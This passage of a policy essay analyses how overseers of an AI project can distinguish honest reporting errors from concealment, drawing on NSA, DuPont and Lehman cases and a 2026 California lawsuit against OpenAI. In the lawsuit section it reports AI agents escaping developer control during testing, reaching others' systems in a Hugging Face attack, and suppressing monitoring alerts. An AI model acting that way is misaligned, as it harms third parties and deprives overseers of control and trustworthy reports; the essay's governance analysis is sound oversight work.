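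Iraq's case depended mostly on how often an innocent country would have such a gap. A country that has destroyed its weapons without keeping records will have a gap in its accounts almost as often as one that still has them. If the two rates are equal, the gap doesn't change the probability that the country still has weapons, however large the missing quantity. The 30% in the example is invented, and a real overseer would have to estimate the rate from the project's past records, from similar organisations, or by asking the project to account for a period in which nothing unusual happened.

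### Signs of deceit

Besides counting gaps, the overseer can look at their pattern.

One sign of deceit is that **every gap favours the project**. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because honest mistakes tend to favour the project too. Staff recheck a result that makes them look bad and accept one that makes them look good. If honest mistakes were as likely to hurt the project as to help it, ten out of ten would help it about once in 1,000 times. If 80% of them favour the project, ten out of ten would do so about 11% of the time. A one-sided pattern is stronger evidence if the mistakes are also hard to make by accident. The NSA's misdescription favoured the agency, and it may still have been an honest mistake.

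Deceit is more likely if the project **corrects its reports only after outsiders discover the error**. Twice, the EPA got DuPont's missing data from an opposing lawyer. The Justice Department, by contrast, told the surveillance court about the alert list six days after its lawyers learned of it. The overseer should compare the date of each correction with the date when staff first knew of the error, because a journalist may report an error while the project is still honestly working through its logs. Even these dates may not show whether the error was honest. Some NSA staff had always known which numbers were on the list, but had apparently never noticed that the court believed something else.

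**Definitions that change after the fact** are suspicious too, and the overseer can test for them by asking for documents that predate the dispute. In the NSA's case, advice from its lawyers in May 2006 already applied the court's condition to the archived records, so nobody had invented the distinction in 2009 as an excuse. But the same papers included procedures which, on a close reading, showed that the list held unapproved numbers, three months before the agency told the court otherwise. The private definition could also explain only why staff used the list, not why the reports described the numbers on it wrongly.

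The overseer should also find out whether the project **acts on its own report**. Lehman's staff calculated the bank's leverage with and without Repo 105, so they knew that the published figure was flattering. The NSA built its system so that a match with an unapproved number could not start an automatic search of the archive, which suggests that the agency took the approval condition seriously.

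Taken together, the signs in the NSA's case suggest that carelessness and a self-serving reading of the rules are more likely than a plan to deceive the court, though someone who gave more weight to the May 2006 procedures could reasonably disagree.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A dispute that began in late 2026 shows how hard it is to tell error from deceit while the facts are still coming out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. OpenAI responded that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November Bonta sued the company in San Francisco.

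The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about how safely it tests its models, and of creating a public nuisance by letting dangerous agents reach other people's systems.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. It says the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms.

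OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its framework for identifying when AI agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. His reply, as reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), doesn't address the specific complaint about the subpoena.

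Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, which makes it sound as if there were 79 other attacks like it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 are losses of control that OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. The opening of the complaint doesn't define "lost control" or give the number of tests. The true number of incidents could be higher than 80, since OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

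The state has a stronger argument about the list. Somebody at OpenAI must have counted the cases to give a figure of more than 80, so the company probably has some record of each one. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Messages to outsiders can't supply the missing information, because they cover only the incidents OpenAI chose to tell someone about.

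A thin response can have innocent causes. Less than seven weeks passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit, and OpenAI was still searching an enormous quantity of logs. Lawyers may also object to parts of a subpoena or negotiate its scope, which looks like stonewalling to the other side. The signs of deceit are also mixed. OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki only after reporters found out about it, but it told Australia about a break-in that Australia might never have noticed, and it supplied the figure of 80 itself.

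No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the suit. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated in his newsletter on 22 November his claim that OpenAI had put growth ahead of safety. The complaint is so far one side's account, and a partner state should treat it as a reason to ask OpenAI for the list.

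### A graded response

The NSA case suggests that overseers should decide what they need before they decide what the project intended. If the court had first tried to prove who lied, the searches might have continued for another year.

How sure an overseer should be before it acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let B be the harm that a response prevents if the project is concealing something, and C the harm it does if the project is honest. The response is worthwhile if the probability of concealment is above C ÷ (B + C). An extra inspection of an honest project might do a ninth as much harm as inspecting a dishonest one would prevent, so a probability above 10% justifies it. Cutting off an honest project's funding might do three times as much harm as cutting off a dishonest one's would prevent, which raises the threshold to 75%. In the example above, missing hours alone justify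 the inspection. Two independent failures, which put the probability of concealment at 80%, would justify cutting off funding, but two failures with a common cause, which put it at 57%, would not.

| Response | When to use it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrected report** within a fixed time, with the cause of the error and the date staff first knew | Any material gap, whatever the cause | The overseer accepts the correction |
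| **Wider access**, such as raw logs, interviews and outside auditors | An unexplained gap, a late correction or a second gap | A set period of accurate reports |
| **Approval in advance** for particular activities, such as training runs above a certain size | The overseer can no longer rely on the project's reports about them | An independent review finds that the controls work |
| **Fines** | Negligence, or a refusal to answer, with larger sums for deliberate concealment | Payment, and correction of the report |
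| **Suspension** of the project's funding, or of a partner's voting rights if that partner helped to conceal | Strong evidence of deliberate concealment, from sources that don't share a cause | A vote of the other partners, on conditions set at the start |

The project should be able to respond to the evidence at every step, and a neutral arbiter should decide whether concealment was deliberate. A partner state accused of helping the project must not be able to veto its own suspension. If delay could be dangerous, the overseer should be able to skip the earlier steps and require approval in advance, because that requirement is reversible and needs no finding of guilt.

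Florida's attorney general has already asked for more than corrections. According to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, the attorney general sought an injunction to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight. Much like the surveillance court's order, the injunction would let the company keep working as long as an outsider was checking its work.

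Fines can be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI spends on log review in a day. A court might count differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct. But for a rich project, an order that changes what it may do will usually matter more than a fine. Even the EU's much larger maximum fines will usually matter less than such an order if the project expects to earn far more by finishing first.

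### What leverage partner states keep

The surveillance court had power over the NSA because the permission it granted expired every few months, and the NSA had to ask for it again with a new report. The judge could attach conditions to the next permission or refuse it, without having to win a lawsuit or persuade Congress.

Partner states should copy this while the project still needs them. A state that has promised $12 billion can pay it all at the start, or pay $1 billion each quarter for three years, each time after accepting that quarter's report. Paying quarterly gives the state something to withhold until the last payment, but the threat weakens as the remaining sum shrinks, and it is weakest at the end, when the project's models are probably most dangerous.

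Partners lose their financial leverage if the project can earn or borrow enough elsewhere. Control over physical resources lasts longer. A partner may host data centres, supply their electricity, or be home to a company that makes essential equipment, as the Netherlands is to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Refusing to sell new machines doesn't affect chips the project already has, but a partner can act faster against a data centre on its own territory, because it can switch off the power. Partners could also require chips that stop working unless several governments renew a licence, if engineers can make such chips hard to tamper with. But a quarrel between governments could then shut down a project that had done nothing wrong.

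A threat also has to be believable. A partner that suspends its funding may lose access to the most powerful AI in the world, so the project may doubt that it would do so. Smaller penalties are more believable, as are penalties that apply automatically unless the partners vote to waive them. Partners will do better if they act together, because a project that is far ahead can replace one of them more easily than all of them. Britain's experience with the atomic bomb is discouraging, because Britain had little left to withhold once the American programme had outgrown its own.

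Dependence can also limit a regulator at home. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. Half of it went to deals linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued, which is better evidence of his office's independence than any promise, but a state would have more to lose by asking a court to halt a company's main work than by asking for documents.

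If a project needs none of its partners' money, equipment or territory, only the host country's laws and police can still compel it. Partners abroad would then depend on the host country to act, and it may want the project to win.

### Whether heavy penalties discourage candour

A project that discovers its own mistake can report it and face a certain, smaller penalty, or hide it and risk a larger one. Suppose the fine is $5 million for a reported mistake and $40 million for a hidden one, and the overseer has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden mistake. Hiding it costs $4 million on average, so a project that cares only about money will hide it. Making both fines ten times larger widens the difference, because reporting would then cost $50 million and hiding would cost $40 million on average.

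The overseer can instead make honesty the cheaper choice by cutting the fine for reported mistakes to $1 million, or by raising the chance of discovery to 20%, which makes hiding cost $8 million on average. Heavy penalties therefore discourage candour when they apply to the incident itself, whoever reports it, but not when they apply to concealment that the overseer has a reasonable chance of finding.

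There is a little evidence that pressure doesn't always silence people. The EPA reported that it received more warnings about chemicals after it took action against DuPont. In January 2009 the surveillance court raised the possibility of contempt, and the following month the government told the court about more violations that the NSA had found in its own review. But government lawyers have professional duties to a court, so they may be more forthcoming than a company would be.

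Companies may draw the opposite lesson from the California suit. OpenAI gave the attorney general's office a number, and the state put it on the third page of its complaint. The state would answer that it sued partly because the company gave little else. But another developer's lawyers could well advise their client not to make such a count.

An overseer can promise, as the model clause does, not to use a promptly reported mistake to increase a fine, while keeping the right to restrict a dangerous activity. Such a promise from one authority could not have reassured OpenAI much in 2026. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI along with other AI companies, and that Iowa was leading a request for information from 15 states. At least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT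 users. Anything it told one of these authorities might reach the others. Partner states can avoid this problem because their single agreement can bind them all to treat a prompt correction the same way.
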